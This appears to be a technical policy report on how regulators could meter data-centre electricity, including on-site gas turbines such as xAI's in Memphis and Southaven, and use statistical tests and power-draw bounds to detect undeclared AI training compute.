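Vercellino and colleagues' simulation of an inference site implies a much lower figure still. Dividing the site's energy by the number of requests it completed gives about 0.02 Wh per request when the servers are 20% occupied and 0.013 Wh when they are 80% occupied. These figures exclude cooling and apply to fairly short exchanges with Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024. Even with the same model and hardware, keeping the servers busier cut the energy per request by more than a third.

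A regulator should not estimate a site's total energy use by multiplying any of these figures by the number of requests. A median is especially unsuitable, because a few long tasks can use far more energy than the typical prompt, and the median would stay the same if those tasks doubled in length. It is safer for the operator to meter the total for inference and, if an average is needed, divide that total by the number of requests.

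### Why world totals disagree

Global estimates vary even more in absolute terms. *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) cites estimates of the world's data centre consumption in 2020 that range from 196 to 1,200 TWh, a sixfold difference.

Some researchers work from the bottom up, multiplying the number of servers by an assumed power and PUE. According to Wang, Han and Wei, utilisation at real sites ranges from less than 10% to nearly 100%, and PUE from about 1.1 to more than 2. Servers that draw 20% of their working power when idle average 28% of working power if they are busy 10% of the time, and 92% if they are busy 90% of the time. For the same number of servers, combining the lower average with a PUE of 1.1 and the higher one with a PUE of 2 gives totals that differ by a factor of six. No careful researcher would choose the extreme values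 for every site, but the example shows how plausible-looking assumptions about utilisation and PUE can produce a gap this large even when researchers agree on the number of servers.

Other researchers work from the top down, starting with utilities' meter readings. The readings are accurate, but someone has to decide which customers are data centres. A server room in an office block often shares a meter with the offices. Utilities' customer categories also have little to do with computing. The EIA notes that a supplier may list a large data centre as an industrial customer because of how much electricity it uses, so a total for commercial customers would not include it.

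The lack of a complete list of sites weakens both approaches. The EIA ran into this problem in its pilot, which tried to measure data centres as a separate type of building and got only nine replies from 50 buildings. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that reliable statistics would need both the industry's cooperation and a high-quality frame, the list from which a survey draws its sample. Better cooperation alone would not have been enough, because the national total also depends on how many data centres there are. If all 50 had replied and averaged 20 GWh a year, the total would have been 20 TWh with 1,000 such buildings and 60 TWh with 3,000.

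The EIA began its 2026 pilots with a better list, but it let each company report on as few as one data centre, so the replies would not have listed every site even if every company had answered.

Wang, Han and Wei suggest building the list into the electricity system, giving each data centre a standard description and a direct link to its meter readings in the grid company's records. The description would include its rated IT power and whether it shares a building. They note that the EU's reports lack consistent identifiers and a direct link to meter readings. In China, grid companies often learn about a project only when its developer applies for a connection, and then rely on the developer's declared power demand. A link to the meter would show how much electricity each listed site takes from the grid, but it would not split the reading from a shared meter or show what the servers were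 doing.

### Looking for training in power-plant emissions

Researchers outside the companies rarely have any of these readings. In *The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Choi (2026) instead tried to detect training runs at two Google data centres from the emissions of nearby power plants. Choi inferred from public announcements that Google had trained its GLaM and PaLM models in Mayes County, Oklahoma, between November 2021 and February 2022, and part of Gemini 1.0 in Council Bluffs, Iowa, in mid-2023.

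Large American fossil-fuel plants have to report their hourly emissions. To find the plants most likely to supply each data centre, Choi looked at local electricity prices, which tend to move together in places that depend on the same congested power lines. Choi compared the coal and gas plants that were close in this sense with a weighted mix of distant plants whose emissions had followed the same trend before the training began. If emissions at the close plants rose above those of the mix during training, the difference was the estimated effect of the training.

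Gas plants showed no consistent increase, but coal plants did. Their carbon dioxide emissions rose by roughly 105,000 to 160,000 tonnes per plant per month in the months with significant results. Choi puts the total at 0.8 to 1.6 million tonnes, depending on how strict the statistical test is.

There are good reasons to doubt that training caused all this. The results come from two coal plants in Oklahoma and three in Iowa, and a plant can run more for many other reasons, such as an outage at a neighbouring one. The timing also depends on the method. When Choi analysed the logarithm of emissions in Oklahoma, only December 2021 was significant at the usual 5% level, but in tonnes the significant months were November, January and February. The Iowa estimates in tonnes were significant only at the looser 10% level.

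The size of the effect is a bigger problem. For Oklahoma, Choi estimates 788,000 tonnes of extra carbon dioxide over three months. Coal plants emit about a tonne per MWh, so this implies roughly 370 MW of continuous extra coal power. The Oklahoma cluster that Google announced in 2022 had 32,768 AI chips, and PaLM used 6,144 chips. At a generous 1 kW each, all 32,768 would draw about 33 MW, roughly an eleventh of what the estimate implies. Choi used tonnes for the total partly to keep the estimates within what the coal plants could produce, but they should also stay within what the data centre could use.

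The study found unusual coal generation near both data centres at about the right times. It could not link that generation to training because Choi had neither the sites' hourly load nor the actual dates of the training runs. A register that held both would let a researcher check whether a data centre's load rose when the coal plants' output did, and by how many megawatts.

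## Accounting for power generated on site or off the grid

Utility records don't include the electricity that data centres generate for themselves. Developers are building more on-site plants because connecting to the US grid can take up to seven years, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data centre projects, found plans for 46 data centres with a combined capacity of 56 GW to generate their own power.

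### How much there is

In March 2026, data centres worldwide were running about 2 GW of on-site gas generation and had plans for about 114 GW, according to BloombergNEF figures reported in Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Almost 90% of the projects were in the US, and construction had begun on about 7.5 GW. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* forecasts that behind-the-meter data centre capacity will reach 3 GW by the end of 2026.

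Such totals go out of date within weeks. xAI, now part of SpaceX, appears to have added more than 500 MW of turbines at one plant between mid-March and early May, which is a quarter of BloombergNEF's worldwide total.

Forecasts of on-site generation differ partly because some count the demand it will serve and others count the equipment ordered. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Enverus that on-site generation will serve 22.5 GW of new US data centre demand from 2026 to 2030, about 36% of the capacity added. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of firm equipment orders. Orders should exceed demand, since a site without a grid connection needs spare generators. Plans are weaker evidence of future generation than orders, because announcing a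 power plant costs much less than buying one.

On-site power is expensive. S&P Global puts the full cost at $160 to $170 per MWh, at least twice what large customers typically pay a utility, and most analysts expect operators to move to the grid when they can. A Vantage Data Centers site in Virginia has run entirely on its own gas turbines since September 2025, but the company plans to connect it to the grid eventually. The utility's records would then show a large new load, even if the computers were doing the same work as before.

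### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

In June 2024, the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build a very large computing site, later called Colossus 1, in the city, but said little about its power supply. By May 2025, the local utility was supplying 150 MW, 8 MW through an existing substation and 142 MW through a new one, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and Oil & Gas Watch reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, approved the request. The local utility expected to deliver the additional power that autumn.

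In the meantime xAI used gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents the company's opponents, sets out the dates in *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. In August 2024 it asked the county health department for the site's permits, and the department found none. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. In April, aerial photographs showed 35, with a capacity of 422 MW, according to SELC's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025). The mayor said that only 15 were running. SELC arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which showed that 33 of the 35 were hot.

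The county held that temporary turbines needed no permit for 364 days. In July 2025 it approved 15 permanent ones, and xAI removed the rest. FAS counted 12 in a satellite image from that October. In December the county's air pollution board voted six to one to end an appeal against the permit, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. The board never decided whether the temporary turbines had been legal. FAS describes the 35 turbines as a clear violation of permits offered in 2024, but this does not match SELC's dates or the county's position.

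By then xAI was doing much the same in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from its second data centre, Colossus 2, across the state line in Memphis. In July 2025 the company told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to install turbines. Four days later the regulator replied in a two-paragraph letter that they were exempt, because each would stay on a trailer and leave within twelve months. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites the letter in the civil rights organisation's lawsuit against xAI. SELC says the public had no sign of the turbines until neighbours complained about noise in November.

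| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | Consultant's updates to the regulator |
| December 2025 | 27, with at least 495 MW | Consultant's updates to the regulator |
| Late January 2026 | 15 seen running | Thermal images from a drone |
| 14 April 2026 | 33 | Aerial photographs |
| Early May 2026 | 46 | Spreadsheet sent to the regulator |
| July 2026 | 69 | Regulator's count |

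The drone images come from the news organisation Floodlight, in *A different set of rules*, and the July count comes from Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* (Taft, 2026) reports that xAI installed 19 turbines between late March and early May. Six of them appear in the April photographs. The NAACP relied on a count of 33 when it asked the court to shut the plant down in May. The regulator then told Mississippi Today that there were 46.

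The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens take polluters to court. It asks the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June. DiGangi reports that the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security (*DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, 2026). On 19 October the court ruled that the government could not end the case on its own authority (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026).

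On 30 October the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" and that the regulator's letter does not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*). Mississippi's governor argues that a shutdown would badly disrupt the state's economy. xAI plans to use the temporary turbines until it finishes a permanent plant in early 2027, according to Our Tupelo.

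### What a filing would have shown

A useful filing needs expected MWh and running hours as well as capacity. In early 2025, a filing for Colossus 1 would have listed 422 MW of turbines and 150 MW from the grid. If the site was drawing the 300 MW that xAI had requested, the utility's records, though accurate, covered only half of its power. The turbines would have supplied the other 150 MW, but they could produce nearly three times that much, so their capacity would have been a poor guide to their output. Expected running hours would also clarify how xAI planned to use the 15 permanent turbines. The Greater Memphis Chamber called them an emergency backup, but SELC says the permit xAI applied for would let them run all day, every day.

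A Mississippi air regulator already had most of this information about the turbines in Southaven. xAI told it about them four months before the neighbours complained, and the consultant's spreadsheet appears to give the capacity of each one. But the data centre was in Tennessee, and a register could have linked it to the turbines under one site number. The register should count any generator that feeds a data centre over a private line, wherever the generator is. It also should not exempt turbines because they are on trailers or will be removed within a year, since a company could finish several large training runs in that time.

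### Balancing a site's electricity

Once a register covers every source, a regulator can calculate what a site used in any period:

site use = grid imports + on-site generation − exports − increase in stored battery energy

The 100 MW site in the sample filing has 30 MW of gas turbines. Suppose that in a 30-day month it imports 35,000 MWh, generates 19,500 MWh and exports 300 MWh, and that its batteries hold 40 MWh more at the end than at the start. The site therefore used 54,160 MWh, an average of 75 MW. An official who looked only at the imports would miss 35% of the energy used.

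The battery term hardly matters over a month, but it can matter over an hour. If the batteries supply 40 MW for an hour, the computers draw 40 MW more than the grid and the turbines are providing. Batteries also lose some of the energy that passes through them, and the formula includes this and other electrical losses in the site's use.

Regulators also have to define where the site ends. A gas plant uses some of its own output to run pumps, fans and compressors. If these use 2% of the output, a meter at the generators would read 19,500 MWh in the example, but only 19,110 MWh would reach the data centre. According to Mississippi Today, the plant in Southaven supplies two data centres. A plant like this needs a meter on the line to each one.

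For an off-grid site, every number in the energy balance comes from the operator's own meters, so a regulator who wants an independent figure has to get one from the fuel supplier.

### Checking generation against fuel

A power plant's heat rate is the fuel energy it burns for each kWh it generates. US government statistics put the average for simple gas turbines at about 11,000 British thermal units (Btu) per kWh. The average is about 7,600 for combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat to generate more power. The sample filing declared 237 GWh a year from simple turbines, which the regulator could check in three steps:

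1. Generating 237 GWh at 11,000 Btu per kWh takes 2.6 trillion Btu, or about 2.5 billion cubic feet of gas.
2. Suppose the gas company's bills for the year add up to 3.3 trillion Btu.
3. At the same heat rate, that much gas would generate 300 GWh, which is 63 GWh more than the operator declared.

With the H100s and PUE in the sample filing, 63 GWh is enough for a training run of about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The operator might say that its turbines are inefficient, but that would explain the gas use only if the site had more turbines than it declared. Burning that much gas to generate only 237 GWh would require a heat rate of about 13,900. A turbine running at half power can be that inefficient, but 30 MW of turbines have to average 90% of capacity to generate 237 GWh.

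Some discrepancies are calculation errors. Manufacturers often quote heat rates that exclude the heat carried away by water vapour in the exhaust, whereas American gas bills include it. An inspector who applied such a heat rate to the energy on the bill would overestimate generation by about 11%, or 26 GWh for this site. Assuming the wrong type of plant would cause a much larger error, because 3.3 trillion Btu of gas would generate about 434 GWh in a combined-cycle plant.

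Even for the right type of generator, the national average heat rate could easily be 10% off for a particular plant. The inspector would get a better figure by putting a sealed meter on the generators for a few weeks and working out the plant's own heat rate at several power levels. With diesel, the inspector also has to allow for fuel left in the tanks. This fuel-based method doesn't work for solar panels.

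### Permits, monitors and other evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | Main gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Number and type of generators, and maximum emissions | Exempt generators, and actual use | None if the operator applies before building |
| Emissions monitors | Hourly fuel use, output and emissions | Many small generators, and plants that sell no power | Operators report every quarter |
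| Form EIA-923 | Each plant's fuel and generation | Plants below 1 MW or without a grid connection | About two months, or longer for plants that report yearly |
| Gas company's meter | Fuel delivered to the site | Confidential, and does not show what the gas was for | Usually a month |
| Interstate pipeline postings | Scheduled gas deliveries at each delivery point | Sites that buy from a local gas company | About a day |
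| Satellite or aerial photographs | Number of turbines, and construction progress | Whether the turbines are running | Days to months |
| Thermal images | Which turbines are hot | How much power they are generating | Hours to days |

Form EIA-923 would be ideal for checking a declaration because it gives the fuel and generation for each plant, but plants without a grid connection don't have to file it. The federal programme for hourly emissions mainly covers generators above 25 MW that produce power for sale, and the 27 turbines at Southaven were below that size on average, at 18 MW each.

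An air permit gives the earliest warning of on-site generation, and a regulator can convert its emissions limits into energy. Floodlight reports that xAI's application for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven allowed for more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Burning natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu. At a heat rate of 11,000 Btu per kWh, the plant could generate about 9 TWh a year, an average of just over 1 GW. This is an upper limit, since permit applications usually assume that a plant runs nearly all the time.

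Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, are a much worse guide to energy use because they depend on pollution controls. According to the NAACP, the 33 temporary turbines could emit about 2,500 tons a year, while the permanent plant would emit about 425 tons. The temporary turbines were probably the smaller plant, but a power estimate based on these figures would make them the larger one.

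Measurements of the surrounding air are even harder to interpret. SELC mentions a study based on NASA data in which nitrogen dioxide rose by 3% after xAI arrived in Memphis. Traffic and weather also affect nitrogen dioxide, so nobody could use that rise to calculate how many megawatts xAI was generating.

### The FAS satellite study

FAS compared satellite photographs with what companies and utilities had said about two data centres. One was a 100 MW site that the developer Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel looked nearly complete only in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". But the company had promised to open the site by September 2025, and in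 April it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. Photographs like these would help a regulator spot a late project and ask for a new declaration.

The other case was Colossus 1. The utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 MW. A later substation looked about the same size, so the FAS analyst inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. The estimate based on cooling equipment was much rougher. Epoch AI's method, which uses the number and size of a site's cooling units, gave 200 to 500 MW for Colossus 1, while the published figure was 300 MW. Over a year, the two ends of that range differ by 2.6 TWh.

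The estimate is also of capacity, not actual use, because a photograph cannot show how fast the fans are turning. It also shows nothing about the chips inside, although pictures taken during construction may show where the racks will go. Clouds block the view, and each recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. According to the study, photographs are poorly suited to finding data centres whose location is unknown.

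Two well-documented sites are too few to tell how often an analyst would be wrong. The well-known discovery of turbines at Colossus 1 came from a plane, though FAS argues that satellite images could have shown the same turbines. Thermal satellites may eventually reveal more. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish details as small as 3.5 metres, which might be enough to see heat from buildings and substations. FAS leaves testing this to future research.

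### Bills that would move data centres off the grid

Two bills in Congress could make off-grid sites more common. According to *Power Play* (Bland and Hooshidary, 2026), the DATA Act would exempt new, physically isolated power systems from the Federal Power Act and related laws, as long as they never connect to the wider grid. The GRID Act would require data centres either to generate their own power off the grid or to prove that they will not raise household electricity bills.

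A reasonable argument for the DATA Act is that federal electricity law is mainly about the shared grid, and an isolated system cannot cause a blackout for anyone else or add to the cost of public power lines. Its owner also would not have to wait years for a connection. But its turbines still pollute the air and compete with other customers for gas, and regulators would know less about a growing share of demand. The condition that a site must never connect also does not suit the many operators who see on-site power as temporary.

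The GRID Act's main attraction is that it would protect households from paying for a data centre's power lines. But judging by S&P Global's figures, going off the grid would at least double an operator's power costs, and people living nearby would have to put up with the exhaust. A data centre that stays connected can also help pay for the existing grid. The bill would make data centres disclose their utility usage and financial agreements with utilities, but this would reveal little about an off-grid site.

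Regulators could still get data under either bill. The DATA Act concerns electricity law, so air permits would probably still apply. The EIA's authority to run surveys comes from a separate law. Congress could let a site operate outside the Federal Power Act on condition that the owner reports planned and actual generation and allows the gas supplier to send meter readings directly to the regulator.

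## Comparing metered energy with the declaration

A regulator can check a registered site every month by comparing its declaration with a full set of meter readings, including those from on-site generators. The two will never match exactly, so the regulator has to decide which differences to ask about. It also needs to know how much computing could go unnoticed at a site where the figures closely match.

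### Working out expected use

Energy auditors face a similar problem when they measure how much electricity a renovation has saved. In the standard method, which *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026) sets out, the auditor fits a formula to the building's readings from before the renovation:

metered energy = f(weather, occupancy and other conditions) + error

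The auditor then puts the later conditions into the formula to get an expected value for each later reading. The difference between a reading and its expected value is the residual.

A regulator should not fit the whole formula to a data centre's own history, because whatever the site was running then, declared or not, would count as normal. Data centres also change too fast. LBNL (2019), draft guidance on these audits from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, limits such a formula to conditions between 90% of the lowest and 110% of the highest values in the original data. A site that doubles its servers will soon be outside that range. It seems better to take the computing load from the declaration and to use past readings only to learn how cooling responds to the weather:

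expected power = declared IT load × PUE in that day's weather

The sample site from earlier has 80,000 H100s. Once its training run ends in April, they all run inference, with a declared IT load of 56 MW. If a heatwave raises the PUE from 1.25 to 1.30, the expected power is 72.8 MW. If the grid and the turbines then supply a total of 77 MW, the residual is 4.2 MW, or 5.8% of the expected power.

Cooling is the easier part to predict. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, used a year of ten-minute readings from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Their model predicted the power for cooling and other support equipment from the computing load and the temperature and flow of the coolant. The resulting PUE was within 0.01 of the measured value in 98.7% of test cases. This probably overstates the model's accuracy, because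 the researchers picked the test intervals at random and most had nearly identical neighbours in the training data. But support equipment used only 0.5 to 1.1 MW, while the computing load ranged from 8 to 29 MW, so even a perfect weather correction at a site like this would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

Adding up only the positive residuals can overstate excess energy use. In the same study, Jadhav and Liu counted only the intervals in which Frontier used more power than expected, and found 85 MWh of excess cooling energy over the year. Their model's average error on the test data was 0.026 MW. Over about 8,300 hours, random errors of that size would produce roughly 108 MWh of apparent excess even if the cooling system had worked perfectly. A regulator should therefore let negative residuals offset positive ones.

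### What a tolerance band costs

A regulator that ignores any difference of up to 5% would ignore up to 5 MW at a site with a steady load of 100 MW. On the earlier assumptions for H100s (1 kW per chip, a PUE of 1.6, the 8-bit format and 40% of the peak rate), 5 MW can run about 3,100 chips. In a year, those chips could do roughly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight times the EU's notification threshold of 10²⁵.

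| Tolerance at a 100 MW site | Power | H100s | FLOP in a year | Time to do 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 MW | 625 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 234 days |
| 5% | 5 MW | 3,125 | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 47 days |
| 10% | 10 MW | 6,250 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 23 days |

The totals depend on the assumed PUE and number format. With a PUE of 1.25, the same 5 MW could run 4,000 chips, and the yearly total would be 10²⁶ FLOP. Using the 16-bit format would halve the totals.

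Honest operators could not stay within a 1% band, although it looks attractive in this table. If servers at the sample site are busy 65% of the time instead of the declared 60%, the load rises by more than 5%. That small forecasting error would explain the whole 4.2 MW residual in the heatwave example.

LBNL's guidance suggests two limits on a formula's error, but only the second suits this purpose. The typical error should be below 25% of the average reading, which would be 25 MW at a 100 MW site. The average bias, meaning the error left after the highs and lows cancel out, should be below 0.5%, or 0.5 MW at that site. On the same H100 assumptions, 0.5 MW is enough for about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just below the EU's threshold. A regulator can therefore tolerate fairly large daily errors as long as they cancel out.

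A yearly check would be too coarse, because a 5% band on the yearly total is 43.8 GWh.

### Testing for lasting shifts

A better test looks for small differences that persist. Statisticians use the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, for this. Each day, the regulator divides the residual by its usual day-to-day variation (the standard deviation), subtracts an allowance of 0.5 and adds the result to a running total:

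new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + residual ÷ standard deviation − 0.5)

Random ups and downs tend to return the total to zero, while a lasting increase raises it until it crosses a limit. A second total detects decreases in the same way. According to SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, a limit of about 4.8 gives one false alarm per 370 readings on average. The test then takes about 10 readings to flag a lasting shift of one standard deviation, compared with about 44 for a limit on single readings with the same false-alarm rate.

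Suppose the residuals at a 100 MW site have a standard deviation of 2 MW, and the load rises by 2 MW and stays there. The rise is inside the 5% band, so the band would never flag it. CUSUM would flag it after about ten days on average, by which time the extra power could have supported roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP. After 44 days, it could have supported about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At one false alarm per 370 readings, a site metered daily would produce about one false alarm a year. A regulator monitoring the roughly 1,400 data centres that the EIA expects to survey would get nearly four a day. It could follow up that many by email, but it could not inspect a site each time.

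The real number would probably be higher. SigmaXL's figures apply when each day's error is independent of the last, but a heatwave or a popular new product can affect a data centre for weeks. LBNL notes that patterns in the errors can mean the formula is missing a relevant variable. Regulators should therefore try the test on sites they trust before using it to choose whom to question.

### Innocent causes and the records that confirm them

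When metered energy differs from the declaration, it will probably be lower in most cases. Data centres due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew only 49.8% of the load their developers had requested, according to figures from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid (Haesler, 2025, *2025 RTP Load Update*). S&P Global reports that ERCOT has also moved expected start dates back by 180 days in its forecasts to reflect experience.

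In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues analysed meter data from 54 data centres and cryptocurrency sites in Texas. Over the first 1,000 days of operation, a site's daily peak averaged about 20% of its approved connection capacity. The highest peak a site had reached to date levelled off at 40% to 50% after two years. Half of the conventional cloud sites took more than 88 days from first drawing power to starting real work, and a tenth took more than 1,042 days. Only six of the 54 sites were large AI data centres, so new AI sites may well fill their capacity faster than this sample did.

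A site with a 100 MW connection and daily peaks of 20 MW could triple its load and still be far below its limit, so the regulator needs the operator's latest forecast. The regulator should also ask why if metered energy is far below the declared amount. A low reading breaks no rule, but an overstated declaration is of little use for later checks.

| Cause | What the meters show | Record that would confirm it | Who holds the record |
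|---|---|---|---|
| Late equipment | Load below plan from the start | Purchase orders and delivery schedules | Operator and supplier |
| Low utilisation | Load below plan although the servers are installed | Job logs and server meters | Operator |
| Heat | Cooling load above plan, IT load unchanged | Weather data and cooling meters | Weather service and building owner |
| Fault or power cut | Sudden drop, then recovery | Outage log and repair invoices | Utility and contractor |
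| Surge in users | Inference load above plan | Request counts and job logs | Operator |
| Gap in the readings | Recorded energy too low | The meter's own event log | Whoever runs the meter |

Missing readings are easy to overlook. About 5% of the ten-minute intervals for Frontier are missing because of planned downtime and gaps in the data. If an official counted these as zero, the metered total could fall by as much as the 5% band allows.

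The records also differ in how far a regulator can trust them. Anyone can check the temperature in July, and a supplier can confirm a delivery date. But the operator keeps the job logs and request counts, which are the evidence for low utilisation and a surge in users. The regulator can still check whether the claimed cause is large enough to account for the difference. In an inference site simulated by Vercellino and colleagues, doubling the number of requests raised average power by only half, from 0.26 to 0.39 MW, because idle servers used a good deal of electricity. An operator who said that twice as many requests had doubled the inference load would therefore need to explain the rest of the increase.

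### Query, explanation and inspection

Texas is now trying out such a procedure on planned sites. In August 2026 the governor told ERCOT to verify every data centre going through the connection process. ERCOT (2026) describes the steps:

1. It asks utilities for information about each load of 75 MW or more that has not yet started drawing power.
2. It tells the developer about any inconsistency and gives it a reasonable opportunity to explain.
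3. It may inspect some sites that are due to start before April 2027.
4. It removes from the current round any project that fails the check or does not respond.

ERCOT's report is due on 10 December. Developers had already signed statements that they met the requirements, and ERCOT can now ask for supporting documents, such as contracts and purchase orders. The audit checks plans rather than consumption, but the same steps would work just as well for a site that used more electricity than it declared.

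An early result suggests that regulators should not read much into a bad first filing. Developers have to submit technical models of how their sites will behave on the grid. Only about 18% of the 290 models that ERCOT had reviewed were acceptable the first time, and the rest probably did not all come from developers trying to hide something. Developers get 24 days to fix any problems.

Checking also burdens honest companies. While the audit runs, ERCOT has paused approvals for 17 data centres and cryptocurrency sites that were otherwise ready to start, with a combined planned peak of 6,608 MW. If a site is already operating, it seems better to let it keep running during the query and to inspect it only if there is a large difference that the operator can't explain.

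LBNL's guidance would help officials judge an explanation. It has auditors check whether an unusual event really happened, was big enough to matter, was temporary, and changed the load by a constant amount, and whether it added or removed load. But regulators should not adopt its rule that auditors may leave out up to a quarter of the readings if they can justify it. A 100 MW site can perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a quarter of a year, so a regulator should keep every reading and attach the explanation to it.

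### Why one reading fits many workloads

Suppose the residual is zero. The site used exactly the energy it should have, but that does not prove it did only the computing it declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how large the uncertainty is. Their model of a chip's power is simple:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

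Overhead is the power the chip uses whatever it computes, including when it is idle. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which a power meter can measure. On Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100, the researchers measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation in the 16-bit format.

If an A100 draws 300 W and 80 W of that is overhead, 220 W is left for computing. That is enough for 200 trillion operations a second if each operation uses 1.10 picojoules, but only 100 trillion if each uses 2.19. Both rates are consistent with the meter reading, and a more accurate meter would not help to choose between them.

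### The β bound

Kimpson and colleagues summarise this uncertainty in a number, β, which is the largest amount of undeclared computation that could be consistent with an energy reading. They express it as a share of the computation the machine could do in the same period in the declared number format. A β of 0.1 means that the machine could have done undeclared work equal to a tenth of that capacity.

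Two limits apply, and β is the smaller of them:

β = min [ h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_min + ΔE ÷ (r_min × C), (1 − h) × γ ]

- h is the declared work as a share of the machine's capacity, C.
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per operation for the declared work.
- r_min is the lowest energy per operation for any undeclared work.
- ΔE is the uncertainty in the overhead energy.
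- γ is how fast the machine can do the undeclared work compared with the declared work.

The part before the comma is the energy limit, which is the energy that the regulator cannot account for divided by the least energy an extra operation could use. This limit grows with declared work, because the exact use of more energy is uncertain. The part after the comma is the capacity limit, which is the machine time that the declared work leaves free. It shrinks as declared work grows and reaches zero at full capacity.

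β is therefore largest somewhere in between. For the A100, that is where declared work takes up 42% of capacity. The measured range of 1.09 picojoules, divided by an r_min of 0.51, is 2.14, and the overhead term is 0.26. The energy limit is 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26, or 1.16. The A100 is twice as fast in the 8-bit format as in the 16-bit one, so the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16.

That maximum falls awkwardly close to 40% of the peak rate, the level the sample declaration assumes for training. The gap at 40% is probably smaller than the formula implies, because chips spend much of the remaining 60% waiting for data and are not really free for other work. When Kimpson and colleagues replaced the manufacturer's peak rates with the rates they measured, the worst case fell from 1.16 to 0.91.

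### What the A100 results mean for a regulator

In the worst case, an energy total cannot rule out undeclared work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the undeclared work might use a faster format. It assumes that the meter is accurate and that inspectors have confirmed the declared work and its format by other means. A regulator with only the meter would know even less. If the undeclared work had to be in the 16-bit format, which Kimpson and colleagues consider highly likely for training a leading model, the worst case would be 0.66.

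The worst case combines the extremes of several measurements, and perhaps no real job could reach them all at once. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of real jobs with the same declared work, where one job in each pair did extra computation. In one pair, the extra work equalled 41% (0.41) of the chip's capacity, yet the energy total passed a test that allowed for three standard deviations of normal variation. The true worst case for this kind of check therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and better analysis of the same total could not bring it below 0.41.

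**0.059, under further restrictions.** A regulator can reduce the uncertainty by learning more than the total. Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column applies the same shares to what 62,500 H100s, as many as a 100 MW site can power, could compute in a year at their full 16-bit rate. This column is only an illustration, since nobody has measured β for H100s or for a whole site.

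| What the regulator knows or assumes | β | Equivalent at a 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Energy per operation of the declared work, from re-running it under the same conditions | 0.34 | 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Any undeclared work resembles one of two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
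| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Even the lowest figure would be about twelve times the EU's threshold and larger than the 5% tolerance band in the earlier example. Regulators debating whether to set the band at 3% or 5% may be focusing on the smaller uncertainty.

Re-running the declared work brings the largest single drop in β, but inspectors could not achieve that drop today. They would have to know the chip's clock speed during the original job, because clock speed affects the voltage and therefore the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock is ready for use, and that without one β would stay at about 1. The β of 0.34 also assumes that the inspectors' chips and the operator's differ by 0.05 picojoules per operation. Identical A100s differed by 2% to 3%, which supports this assumption.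 If the inspectors had to use another manufacturer's chips, the difference might be 0.2 picojoules per operation and β about 0.54.

The weakest assumption behind the 0.059 figure is that undeclared work would resemble one of the two measured workloads. No meter or re-run can confirm this. The overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty, and if inspectors could measure it directly on site, β would fall to about 0.03.

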